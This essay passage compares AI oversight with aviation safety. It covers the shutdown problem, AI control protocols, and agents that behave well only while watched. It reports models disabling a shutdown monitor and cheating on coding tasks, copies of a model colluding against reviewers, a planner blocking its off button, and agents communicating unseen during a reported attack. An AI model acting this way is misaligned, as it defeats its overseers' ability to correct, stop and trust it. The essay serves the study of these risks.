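Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, answered Decker by asking whether the same method would work on Decker himself. He imagined Decker enslaved in Hell by thousands of huge, slow demons, who beat him whenever he makes a mistake and harder when he tries to escape. After some months, Decker no longer makes mistakes or tries to escape. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him and each of his friends, and give them all super-strength.

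Decker asks how they will keep control. One demon replies that beatings have worked so far and will work on new problems as they come up. Another rejects armchair theorising and plans to learn to control strong slaves by experimenting on them. An old scholar trusts insurers to charge more for badly trained slaves. When Decker suggests that people might obey while weak and revolt once strong, the scholar beats him for the thought and treats the question as settled.

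Alexander objects to drawing conclusions about strong systems from weak ones. Metal fatigue develops whether or not an inspector is present, but a captive who wants to escape may well wait until he is unwatched. Months of good behaviour therefore tell the demons little about what he will do when they can no longer punish him. Critics have made the same point with early aviation. For the comparison to hold, the Wright brothers would have needed to worry that aeroplanes might "decide" to fly safely until jets existed and then all crash together, which nobody in 1903 had a reason to test for.

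The story assumes that the captive wants to leave, but whether an AI would have a comparable aim is in dispute. The story shows only that if a system has an aim its overseers would frustrate, and can tell when they are able to do so, they will miss the fault that matters even if they fix every fault they observe. Alexander expects the objection that he treats AI too much like a person, and he offers two kinds of evidence against it.

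Alexander thinks the Hugging Face attack has no counterpart in aviation. He also points to how training works. Penalising unwanted behaviour makes a model do it less often, but nobody knows in detail what else the training changes. Alexander compares this to punishing a child for stealing cookies. The child may come to accept the rule, become afraid of cookies, or learn not to get caught. He thinks the last outcome is especially likely when developers reward success on tests that include impossible tasks and then penalise the cheating they happen to notice. By this account, training can remove the visible fault and leave its cause in place, which does not happen when a mechanic replaces a cracked part.

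In the Astral Codex Ten post, he draws a milder conclusion than his story suggests. He places AI somewhere between aeroplanes and people, and claims only that nobody can now rule out any particular humanlike motive in AI. He thinks that to match the story, AI systems would need longer tasks, a better understanding that getting caught would spoil their chances, and greater capabilities. He also concedes that misbehaviour learned from badly designed tests does not seem to spread readily to other settings, which makes the Hugging Face attack slightly weaker evidence. This somewhat supports Decker, because developers can patch a fault confined to one setting.

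### The comparison with insider threats

Buck Shlegeris works on AI control, by which he means designing safeguards that hold even if the model tries to get round them. In Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention* (2024), he looks to other fields for guidance and finds the closest parallel in insider threats, such as a bank teller who steals from customers' accounts or a programmer who sabotages the company's code. Employers have to give these people access to do their jobs, and every restriction makes them less productive. Developers who deploy an AI face the same trade-off.

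He thinks safety engineering, the discipline that keeps aeroplanes from crashing, fits less well. Its problems usually come from unexpected interactions among many parts, each of which engineers understand. In the 737 MAX crashes, for example, a sensor, a rule for resetting MCAS and a powerful stabiliser were each simple enough to understand, but the crews could not overcome their combined effect. An AI deployment has far fewer parts, and people understand them far less. Safety engineers also usually don't face an opponent, whereas much of what worries Shlegeris is adversarial failure.

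The insider comparison leads to different safeguards. A company can limit its engineers to tools that cover their usual work and require a second person's approval for anything else. Developers can restrict an AI in the same way, and they have some advantages over employers. They can test the AI with realistic fake opportunities to misbehave and retrain it quickly. Shlegeris also wrote that an AI cannot act without its developer's knowledge. That now looks too optimistic, since OpenAI did not at first work out how its agents were communicating before the Hugging Face attack.

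Copies of one AI model can all be disloyal together, a problem employers rarely have with people. Suppose one programmer in a hundred is a spy. If the company picks a random colleague to review each code change, a spy's change will reach another spy only about once in a hundred times. If the programmers are all copies of an AI that is secretly working against the company, the reviewer will be on the same side every time. Aviation's use of redundancy has the same weakness. Comparing two sensors protects the 737 MAX because the two seldom fail in the same way at the same time.

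However, moving from aircraft to insiders means relying less on safety engineering, which Shlegeris credits with the most methodical way of arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. People who guard against insiders mostly rely on checklists, common sense and some mock attacks, and he knows of no systematic way for them to show that their measures are enough.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) recommends that AI developers adopt the safety case, a method used in aviation. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. Safety cases count against the idea that aviation advances only by patching, because engineers have to make the argument about the system as a whole. They are also hard to write for an AI system that might be working against its overseers. Some researchers reply that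 this possibility need not be permanent, and that alignment research exists to give developers grounds for ruling it out. Until that research succeeds, a developer's safety case still has to address it.

### Choosing the comparison

A critic could object to both Decker and Alexander that analogies prove very little. In debates about AI risk, people often introduce a comparison as an illustration and then treat it as evidence. One popular comparison is between training an AI and raising a chimpanzee, which may be charming when young and attack its keeper as an adult. A comparison to a golden retriever would fit the facts about AI just as well but suggest the opposite conclusion. An analogy can count as evidence when it is one case in a reference class, a set of similar cases from which people estimate how often something happens. But then the person using it should look for all the relevant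 cases, not only the ones that suit the argument.

By this standard, aviation is a convenient analogy for an optimist, because people eventually made it very safe, though Narayanan and Kapoor also discuss social media, where regulators were slow and the harm is hard to trace. The captive in Hell is equally convenient for a pessimist. Still, analogies are hard to avoid, because nobody can yet examine the systems in question, and even a forecast that extends present trends depends on a judgement about which past cases the future will resemble. It is probably better to compare two analogies and ask where AI falls between them, as Alexander eventually does, than to rely on either one.

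The opposite fault is to reject every precedent because AI is different. Whatever example a sceptic offers, someone can reply that superintelligence belongs to no known class of cases, that enough intelligence would overcome any obstacle, or that future systems will differ in whatever way makes the example irrelevant. No observation can then count against the claim. Critics of this reasoning add that historians still disagree about the causes of past events even with full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented technology deserve even less confidence. A fair answer is that history cannot settle some questions. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but that is little evidence about AI, which could do so much more directly.

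Critics of the aviation comparison avoid this complaint when they name the step that fails, as Shlegeris does when he explains why using a random reviewer stops working. A developer could work out what to change from his explanation, but not from the claim that "AI is different", and an experiment could show that the explanation is wrong. Decker's flying saucer argument has the corresponding weakness, because if engineers will use exactly the same methods on any invention, no fact about AI could show that those methods are unsuitable for it.

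### The points of disagreement

Three disagreements separate the two sides, and evidence could bear on each of them.

1. **Strategy.** Decker's method needs faults that appear under testing because the system has them. Alexander and Shlegeris are concerned with a system that takes its overseers into account and behaves well for as long as it pays to. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this could happen but expect developers to detect it, partly with the help of other AI systems.

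2. **Inspectability and reach.** Decker thinks people need not understand the inner workings of AI, just as programmers need not read machine code. Yet he also proposes that AIs police one another, and he defends this by imagining a dictatorship that can read its citizens' motives, which is a good deal of understanding. A reader replied that nobody can yet read an AI's motives with confidence. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay counts access to a system's internals as an advantage for defenders, though how large an advantage depends on the design and on investment in the research. Shlegeris and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that developers should restrict what an AI can reach. They differ on how far that will be enough as AI becomes more capable.

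3. **What a good record proves.** Narayanan and Kapoor would let a system earn trust in stages, starting with less critical work. Kapoor and Narayanan also think the incidents of 2026 support them, because the agents' misbehaviour came to light while they were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at covering their tracks. Alexander would answer that a record of obedience under supervision describes a system that people could still punish. An aeroplane's safety record does not have this problem, because the aeroplane would have flown no differently if nobody had been keeping count.

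## Whether resistance depends on a model of the overseer

The autopilot at Nagoya worked against its crew for half a minute, although nothing in its design represented a crew. Alexander and Shlegeris worry about a different case, a system that predicts someone may stop it and acts on that prediction. An observer might call both resistance, but they follow different rules, as simple arithmetic can show.

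### Why a feedback controller pushes back

Imagine an autopilot that keeps an aircraft on its path by moving the stabiliser according to this law:

stabiliser movement per second = *k* × (target height − actual height)

The constant *k* sets how strongly the controller reacts. If *k* is 0.1 degrees per second for every 100 feet, an aircraft 200 feet too low gets 0.2 degrees of nose-up movement each second, or 6 degrees in half a minute if the gap doesn't close. Real trim systems are more complicated, but this law is enough to produce the conflict.

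The pilot does not appear in it. The pilot moves the elevator, the elevator moves the aircraft, and only the aircraft's height reaches the controller:

change in vertical speed = *a* × stabiliser angle + *b* × elevator angle + wind

Here *a* and *b* measure how powerful each surface is. When a pilot pushes the column forward, the aircraft drops below its path and the stabiliser moves nose-up to bring it back. The stabiliser would respond the same way to a downdraught that carried the aircraft equally far down. Control engineers call both the push and the downdraught disturbances, meaning outside influences that a controller works to cancel. A harder push opens a larger gap, so the stabiliser moves faster to oppose it. The law contains no forecast of what the pilot will do next, even though this can feel like a struggle to the pilot.

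The control law also does not react to the disconnect button or act to prevent its use, because pressing the button does not change the aircraft's height. Engineers can add a rule that disconnects the autopilot when the pilot pushes hard enough on the controls, as Airbus did for most of the A300's modes. The system then responds to the pilot's force without predicting anything about the pilot.

### Why a planner might block the button

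A planner predicts the outcome of each available action and picks the one with the best expected outcome. Suppose finishing a task is worth 10 to a planner and being stopped is worth 0. The planner predicts a 0.4 chance that its overseer will stop it if it leaves the stop button alone. Blocking the button would reduce that chance to 0.1 but subtract 1 from the payoff.

- Leaving the button alone yields 0.6 × 10 = 6.
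- Blocking it yields 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8.

The planner therefore blocks the button, and would do so at any cost below 3.

The planner's model of the overseer is just two numbers, 0.4 and 0.1, but the result depends on them. If the planner predicted a 0.4 chance of being stopped whatever it did, blocking the button would yield 5 and leaving it alone would still yield 6, so the same goal would produce no resistance. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) gives a real example, DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero. MuZero almost certainly has no information that people could shut it down and no means of preventing it, so whether it shuts down depends only on what people want.

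A feedback controller can resist its overseer without any model of them, while a planner needs at least a crude one. The planner's resistance is also harder to contain. The trim law opposes a push only while the push lasts, and only by moving the stabiliser. A planner can act before anyone reaches for the button, and can use any means it predicts will lower the 0.4.

One early remedy is to make shutdown as valuable to the planner as success. If being stopped is also worth 10, leaving the button alone yields 10 whatever the overseer does, and blocking it yields 9. The two values need not match exactly, because blocking carries a penalty. With these numbers, any value for shutdown above about 6.7 removes the motive to block. A value well above 10 gives the planner a reason to get itself stopped.

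This remedy, known as utility indifference, gives the planner no reason to keep the button working. Suppose the button's wire breaks and repairing it would reduce the planner's utility from 10 to 9.5. The planner would leave the wire broken. Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to repair such a fault or at least report it. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists this among several gaps in the method. An indifferent agent also has no reason to make sure its overseer gives the right instruction, or to avoid building helpers that ignore the button. A later version, causal indifference, gives an agent reason to prepare for any instruction without trying to influence which one it gets. This addresses the problem of helpers, but the agent still has no reason to keep its overseer properly informed.

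### A test of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to tell these systems apart by experiment. It defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe blocks the water well, but it would not change shape if somebody widened the pipe, so it is not an agent. A mouse that usually finds cheese on the right is an agent, because it goes left once it learns that the cheese is now usually on the left.

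A thermostat alone fails the test. If an engineer rebuilds the heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold. But the thermostat's designers would have built a different one if they had known about the change, so by the test, the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent.

An autopilot that follows the trim law gets the same result. Suppose a mechanic reverses the stabiliser's wiring, so that every nose-up command lowers the nose. As the aircraft sinks, the autopilot commands more nose-up movement, which makes the aircraft sink faster. If the manufacturer's engineers were told about the wiring, they would reverse the sign of *k*. They also adapt to pilots, as Airbus did when it changed the A300's software. At Nagoya, only the people who designed the aircraft had a model of the pilot.

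Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that whether a system counts as an agent depends on which variables the investigator includes. An investigator therefore has to decide whether Boeing is part of the system before saying whether MCAS was an agent.

Passing this test does not make something a strategic agent. The mouse passes without predicting anything about an overseer, and so might an autopilot that measured the effect of its own control surfaces and adjusted to it in flight. A narrower test would be to change how the overseer behaves and check whether the system changes too. Kenton and colleagues come close to this with an example in which a person can override an agent's decisions, and the agent's best policy generally depends on how the overrides work. The planner with the stop button would pass the narrower test. If the chance of its overseer stopping it fell to 0.05, leaving the button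 alone would yield 9.5 and blocking it would yield at most 9, so the planner would no longer block the button. The trim law would fail because it would be the same with any pilot.

### Controllers that learn from interruptions

Learned controllers fall between the trim law and the planner. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and comes to favour the actions that earned more. Kenton and colleagues count the training process as an agent but not, in general, the finished policy (the rule for choosing actions), because a frozen policy no longer adapts. Such a policy may calculate nothing about an overseer and still be shaped by how overseers behaved during training.

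*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test environments for learning systems, explains how a system can come to resist shutdown. If shutdown brings a return of zero, the system does better by preventing it when it expects a positive reward from carrying on, and by causing it when it expects a negative one.

Whether a system learns to avoid its operator can depend on a detail of its training algorithm. Suppose a warehouse robot can take route A, worth 10, or route B, worth 7. On route A, an operator intervenes half the time and steers the robot home, which is worth 0. Sarsa, an "on-policy" algorithm, values route A by what happened there, including the interventions. Its estimate for route A is therefore 5, and the robot learns to take route B and avoid the operator. Q-learning, an "off-policy" algorithm, values route A by the best action available there, whether or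 not the robot got to take it. Its estimate stays at 10, so the robot keeps taking route A despite the interventions.

Neither algorithm represents the operator, yet the Sarsa robot ends up avoiding her. Resistance can therefore come from past interruptions as well as from predicting future ones. An autopilot trained like the Sarsa robot might learn to avoid the kinds of approach where pilots usually take over. But it would learn to avoid only the kinds of interruption it met in training, whereas a system that plans ahead could block a button that nobody had ever pressed.

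In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong set out to design learners that do not pick up such habits. They call a learner safely interruptible if, despite interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes how their scheme limits interruptions early on, so that the system can explore, and makes them more reliable as learning proceeds. Q-learning meets this definition of safe interruptibility if it explores enough, and a simple modification can make Sarsa meet it too. In *Interruptibility* (2017), Yudkowsky gives a rough version of the idea for learners that build a model of their environment. After an interruption, the trainer updates the system as though it had received exactly the reward it expected, so the interruption counts as neither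 good nor bad.

This works for a system that does not represent its own off switch. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, points out that the method requires a description of the world that leaves out both the agent and the shutdown signals. A capable planner's description would probably include both, and the planner could then work out that interruption would interfere with its goals, even if it had no bad experiences with interruption in training.

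### Thornley's theorem

The planner with the stop button had particular numbers and a simple way of weighing them. Thornley proved that the same behaviour follows from much weaker assumptions. An agent faces a shutdown button and has three options. It can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to cause somebody to press it. These actions change the probability of a press and nothing else, so manipulating the button is free. The first theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

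1. Its preference between two prospects does not depend on which other options are available.
2. It predicts what would follow each action, including its own next choice, and judges its present options by those predictions.
3. It does not care in itself whether it tried to manipulate the button, only about what else happens.
4. It is indifferent when probability shifts between outcomes that it ranks equally.
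5. Its preferences are transitive, so that if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
6. It prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y as the alternative, to a lower one.

Such an agent will reliably try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects after an unpressed button to what it expects after a pressed one, and will reliably try to cause the press if it has the opposite preference. In outline, the second condition turns each action into a gamble between a pressed and an unpressed button. The third and fourth ensure that, for the agent, the three gambles differ only in their odds, and the sixth makes it choose the gamble with the best odds of the result it prefers.

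A second theorem makes it unlikely that a useful agent could escape by having no preference about the button. Thornley imagines an agent that discovers facts and has twelve possible runs: six short ones, in which it finds between zero and five facts, and six long ones. If the agent always prefers more facts among runs of equal length, and can rank all the runs, it can be neutral about at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short run and a long one. In the remaining pairs, of which there are at least 30, it has a reason to want the button pressed or unpressed.

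A third theorem drops the assumption that an agent can manipulate without giving anything up. An agent patient enough to give up 50 facts now for 101 later would also give up the 50 to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from getting the 101. Patience makes agents useful, because a system that cares only about its next step will make little progress on a long task, but it also makes them willing to give up more to keep running.

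The trim law fails the second condition because it predicts nothing. Thornley finds it hard to see how an agent could be useful without thinking at least one step ahead. Autopilots are useful without thinking ahead, but their engineers have thought ahead and given them a narrow task.

The third condition looks easiest to break, since developers could train an agent to dislike tampering with its button, but Thornley doubts that this would be safe enough. An agent penalised for physically blocking the button might learn to avoid only that. It could still mislead the person who wants to press it, build a decoy or get another agent to interfere. Even a general aversion might be too weak when acting against it would bring an unusually large gain.

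### When an agent has reason to defer

In the cases discussed so far, an agent's model of its overseer has only given it reasons to resist. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a case in which a better model gives the agent a reason to accept correction. A robot wants whatever its human overseer wants, but is unsure what that is. It can act at once without allowing her to stop it, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or announce its plan and let her decide.

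Suppose the robot's planned action is worth +4 to its overseer with probability 0.6 and −6 otherwise. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0. If she always knows whether the action is good, she will allow it when it is and stop it when it isn't, so deferring to her has an expected value of 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. The robot does better by leaving her in charge because it learns from her decision whether the action is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational overseer is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

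Now suppose that the robot is 95 per cent sure that the action is good, and that the overseer blocks 20 per cent of good actions and allows 20 per cent of bad ones. Acting at once yields 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 6 = 3.5. Deferring yields 0.95 × 0.8 × 4 − 0.05 × 0.2 × 6 = 2.98, so the robot bypasses her.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a perfect overseer | Deferring to one who errs 20% of the time |
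|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| 95% | 3.5 | 3.8 | 2.98 |

When the robot is 95 per cent confident, it defers only if the overseer errs less than about 7 per cent of the time. When it is 60 per cent confident, it defers even to an overseer who errs 20 per cent of the time.

The robot has no reason to defer if it treats the overseer's decision as a chance event, like a lightning strike. The value of deferring is then a weighted average of the values of acting and switching off, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. The planner with the stop button treated its overseer this way, as a 0.4 chance of losing 10. Having a model of the overseer therefore does not settle whether an agent resists. It also matters whether the agent wants what the overseer wants and treats her decisions as evidence of what that is.

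Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not want a machine to defer to everybody. For example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. The autopilot of Aeroflot 593 could not choose whom to obey and yielded to the captain's son. But a machine that can disregard a child's commands can also disregard those of a competent adult it has misjudged. Carey and Everitt note that such an agent may ignore instructions if it starts with inaccurate beliefs about what people value. This is a serious weakness because an overseer would most need to correct an agent when its beliefs were wrong.

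Developers cannot solve this just by making the robot less sure of itself. A robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. The game also assumes that the robot can learn what the overseer wants only from her decision. If it could learn this another way, it might disable the switch, find out what she wants and then make the decision itself.

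### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad argues that none of the theory shows that people would struggle to shut down an agent that was about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He responds to the familiar argument that staying on helps with almost any goal by pointing out that an agent may have many goals. Staying on might help with one goal and conflict with another, such as respect for what people want, and a catastrophe would frustrate many goals. The familiar argument needs a further premise about which goals agents will have and how much each will matter.

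Thorstad's objection to Thornley's theorem is that it describes only what an agent prefers when nobody has asked it to stop. The objection uses the example of a dog that has picked up something disgusting on a walk. The dog would rather eat it than drop it, but when its owner says "drop it", it would rather drop it. Thorstad thinks a request to stop could change an agent's preferences in a similar way. The request is evidence that carrying on may lead to something terrible, so the agent may now expect more from shutting down. It also makes tampering with the button an act of disobedience, and an agent that cared about people's wishes would not be indifferent to that. The third condition would then fail without any special training about buttons.

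The point about evidence depends on the same conditions as the off-switch game. A request sways an agent that is unsure of itself and trusts its overseer, but not one that is 95 per cent confident and thinks its overseer is wrong a fifth of the time. A strategic agent might also foresee the request and act before it comes. An agent that cared about people's wishes would also have reason not to pre-empt the request, so much depends on whether developers can produce that kind of care. Thornley argues that nobody yet knows how to make agents that always do what people want. Thorstad answers that an agent could fall well short of that and still stop when somebody urgently warned it of a catastrophe. Thorstad's answer seems right as a criticism of what the theorem proves, but it does not show that future agents will care even that much.

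Thorstad also challenges a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023). They assume that training leaves an agent with some reward function that fits its training, and that every function that fits is equally likely. They then put the agent in an unfamiliar situation where it can shut down or move to various new states. For each reward function that favours shutting down, swapping two of its values gives one that favours staying on. With enough new states, the functions that favour shutting down become a small minority.

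Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood because it implies that an agent that had learned not to steal goats or garden snakes would have learned nothing about whether to steal an unattended albino snake. Current models generalize much better than that. Thorstad accepts the weaker worry that training may include too few shutdown requests for a model to learn how to respond to them. Developers could address this by including more.

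### Designs that remove the incentive

In several recent designs, researchers try to change what an agent wants so that it has no reason to resist. Thorstad warns that such designs can carry a high "safety tax", a loss of performance accepted for the sake of safety.

Thornley's own proposal drops the assumption that an agent can rank every outcome against every other. The agent has preferences only between runs of the same length, so it tries to do as well as it can in a run of any given length but has no reason to give anything up for a longer one. Thorstad reports that Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in simple grid environments where they collected coins. The agents learned to choose almost at random between shorter and longer runs, and did nearly as well as possible within each.

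Thornley's design reduces performance when a longer run would be much better. In one of Thorstad's examples, a run lasts two steps, but pressing a button adds three more and lets the agent collect both coins in the grid. An ordinary agent presses the button, but Thornley's agent presses it only some of the time, and would do the same if the extra steps were worth a thousand coins. Hudson adds that the design also falls short on safety, because the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain.

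Soares and colleagues set five requirements for a shutdown button. Nayebi proves that no single reward can guarantee all five in every environment where an agent can switch itself off, tamper with its reward or reach catastrophic states that are wrongly rewarded. Nayebi instead proposes giving the agent five separate scores. In order of priority, they cover deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. The scores are weighted so that no success at the task can make up for a failure to defer. If the agent learns the scores imperfectly, the chance of a violation grows with the size of the errors.

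In Nayebi's single-step model, the agent waits for approval whenever it can, even when it is nearly certain that its action is good. This removes the problem of the overconfident robot, but it requires the constant human approval that Narayanan and Kapoor advise against. The design also needs reliable measures of truthfulness and side effects. Nayebi reports that existing measures work for chats of around 4,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and that agents working for hours with software tools will need richer data.

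Hudson claims to have a method that makes almost any goal corrigible, without loss of performance as long as nobody asks for a change. The method lets the agent refuse a shutdown or a change to its goal without penalty. Each time the agent chooses an action, it receives a reward equal to the value expected at that moment, under the original goal, if it were to refuse. It gets this reward whether or not it refuses, plus a small bonus if it accepts.

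For the planner with the stop button, carrying on while refusing any stop is worth 10, and blocking the button is worth 9. With a bonus of 0.1 for accepting a stop, carrying on and accepting is worth 10.1, and blocking the button and accepting is worth 9.1. The best choice is then to carry on with the task, leave the button alone and stop when told to. When Hudson wrote this goal into the prompts of three language models working on impossible coding tasks, the rate at which they disabled a monitor that could shut them down fell from 73 per cent to 1 per cent. The change did not make them more honest in their work, and they still cheated on the tasks about 92 per cent of the time.

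Hudson's method gives the machine a working means of refusal and relies on the machine not to use it, a drawback that an aircraft certifier would notice at once. Like utility indifference, it also gives the agent no reason to sacrifice any utility to repair a broken button. Repairing the wire would reduce the planner's utility by 0.5, from 10.1 to 9.6. An extension discourages the agent from creating incorrigible helpers, but it assumes that developers can list the actions that would create them.

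In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal and useful work its second. Developers would put an off switch just outside the AI's enclosure and keep the enclosure weak enough that any dangerous ability should let the AI get out. For example, visiting a certain website could trigger shutdown, so an AI that gained open access to the internet would immediately use it to turn itself off. Conitzer sees many ways for this to go wrong. The AI might do great damage to make sure it is shut down, or developers might strengthen the enclosure each time it got out, until the safeguard was useless. People might also come to depend on an AI that later finds the switch and turns itself off.

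Conitzer also points out that, for every design in this group, developers have to instil the chosen goal through training, and may end up with a system that seems to pursue it whenever they check but does something else in other conditions. An engineer can work out from the trim law how the stabiliser will respond to any height error. Nayebi proves that no general method can do the equivalent for agents that an attacker may have altered. Somebody could build an agent that misbehaves only if a certain computer program eventually finishes, and no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will. Developers can check an agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps, but this doesn't show what it will do afterwards.

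## Whether the system can be inspected and what it can reach

An engineer can predict how a one-line trim law will move the stabiliser. People who reject the comparison with AI usually assume that engineers can also inspect the far longer software on a real airliner, and they are mostly right. But pilots have often known much less about that software than its designers did, and this contributed to several accidents.

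### How engineers trace flight software

Aviation authorities accept the DO-178C standard as a way to show that flight software is fit for use. It requires documentation and traceability throughout the software's life, which lets authorities audit the work (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025, *Catastrophic Liability*). The requirements get stricter as the harm a fault could do increases, and the strictest level, Level A, is for software whose failure could be catastrophic.

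Suppose a requirement is to lower the nose when the angle of attack is above a threshold, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. Engineers break this into detailed requirements, write code for each one, and derive tests from the requirements, not from the code. Each requirement must have code that carries it out and a test that checks it. Engineers must also remove or justify any code that they can't trace to a requirement.

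At Level A, the tests must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The rule above needs four tests. In one, all three conditions hold and the nose goes down. In each of the other three, a different condition fails and nothing happens. If a programmer had left out the autopilot check, one of these tests would expose the mistake.

This process shows that the software meets its requirements, but the requirements can be wrong. Boeing had specified the reset that let MCAS act again after each of the pilot's trim inputs, so a test based on that requirement would have passed.

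### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth was cruising at 37,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The drop threw almost all the unbelted passengers and crew against the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigated for three years, and its report *In-flight upset* (2011) traces the drop to a weakness in the flight control computers.

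Three units on the aircraft measured the angle of attack. The computers normally averaged the readings from units 1 and 2, and used all three to check for errors. If the reading from unit 1 or 2 suddenly differed from the others, the computers held the last good value for 1.2 seconds. On this flight, unit 1 had begun to send brief false readings, or spikes.

1. A spike from unit 1 made the computers hold the previous value, 2.3 degrees.
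2. After 1.2 seconds, the computers accepted the next readings as valid.
3. Unit 1 was sending another spike at that moment, of 50.6 degrees. Averaged with 2.3 degrees from unit 2, it gave about 26 degrees.
4. Two protective functions responded to this false angle and together moved the elevator 10 degrees nose-down.

Airbus put these values into a simulation and reproduced the recorded elevator movement when the false angle lasted about 0.4 seconds. Other simulations ruled out turbulence and the pilots' inputs as the cause.

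Airbus introduced the weakness while fixing another fault. In December 1991 a test flight showed that an earlier version of the software could reject a correct sensor when the other two were wrong, so Airbus redesigned it and added the 1.2-second hold. Airbus did not find the new problem in its reviews, simulations or safety assessment, although the software had to meet the highest level of DO-178A, an earlier edition of the standard. The safety assessment did list a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two units giving wrong data at once.

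Qantas 72 partly supports the claim that engineers can inspect cockpit automation. Investigators could identify exactly which inputs caused the drop, and Airbus could remove the fault. Airbus also checked how the same computers handled other sensor data and found several lesser weaknesses. But the fault had been in readable software for about 16 years, and it had caused only this one known drop in over 28 million flight hours. The ATSB thought Airbus could probably have found it by checking every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, especially during transitions between modes. Such checking is feasible for a small part of a system but much harder for the whole system.

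The investigators never established why unit 1 failed. It had probably attached the value of one measurement to the label of another. They considered several possible triggers, including a software bug, electromagnetic interference and a high-energy particle striking a chip, but could not confirm any of them. So they could explain what the flight control software did with the bad data, but not what had produced it.

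### What pilots could see

The Qantas crew had two minutes between the first bad data and the drop. They could have prevented the drop by switching off the air data part of unit 1, but they received no message to do so. Instead they got false stall warnings, repeated chimes and a changing list of faults. The ATSB did not think it reasonable to expect them to find the right switch in time. Airbus then issued a procedure for this failure. When it happened on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the faulty source after 28 seconds, and the nose did not drop.

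The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes two visual signs of the stabiliser's position in the Nagoya aircraft's cockpit, an indicator on the centre pedestal and the trim wheels beside it. Both were outside the view of a pilot looking ahead and hard to read in the dark. The captain used the trim only briefly after taking over, which suggests that he did not know how far the stabiliser had moved. Japanese investigators recommended better warnings and a clearer manual.

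According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020), Boeing intentionally omitted MCAS from the 737 MAX pilots' manuals, so pilots did not know that the aircraft had it. AirInsight, a trade publication, quotes the congressional investigation's finding that the FAA approved this omission hours after it approved a redesign of MCAS. PBS's *Inadequate training contributed to Boeing crash in Indonesia, report finds* reports that Indonesian investigators also found no information about MCAS in the flight manual or crew training.

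Boeing also knew more than it told the regulator, which shows that documentation helps an auditor only if the company hands over the relevant parts. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took 10 seconds to respond to MCAS, while the design assumed a response within four seconds. Boeing classed the result as catastrophic, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that it had not told the FAA about the test.

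Pilots also failed to pass on what they had learned. The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, an off-duty pilot in its cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew how to stop it. Afterwards, the captain reported several warnings but, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, did not mention that the crew had used the cutout switches. The next crew faced more than 20 MCAS activations without knowing what had worked.

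A better-placed indicator, a page in a manual or an entry in a log could have fixed each of these failures without making the automation any simpler. Designers' understanding of a system therefore protects its operators only if somebody passes it on in a form they can use within seconds.

### What developers can read in a trained model

The developers of a large language model can read all of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They can also record its inputs and outputs and examine every calculation in between. But nobody wrote the weights to meet a requirement. Developers can specify what they want and test what the model does, but they cannot trace a requirement to the particular weights that carry it out, the way engineers trace requirements to flight code under DO-178C.

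Interpretability researchers try to work out what those weights compute. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, reached particular answers. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation, whose components tend to respond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how those components influenced one another. They then suppressed or strengthened the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its answers changed as they had predicted from the map.

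When the model added 36 and 59, for example, one set of components estimated the approximate total while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools, carrying the 1. Unlike an autopilot, a language model can answer questions about its own behaviour, but its answers may be wrong.

The Anthropic researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured only part of what the model was doing. Like the ATSB in its Qantas investigation, they started from a known output, looked for the cause and tested their explanation. The ATSB could also describe the general conditions under which the fault would recur, but a map of how a model answers one prompt may not apply to another.

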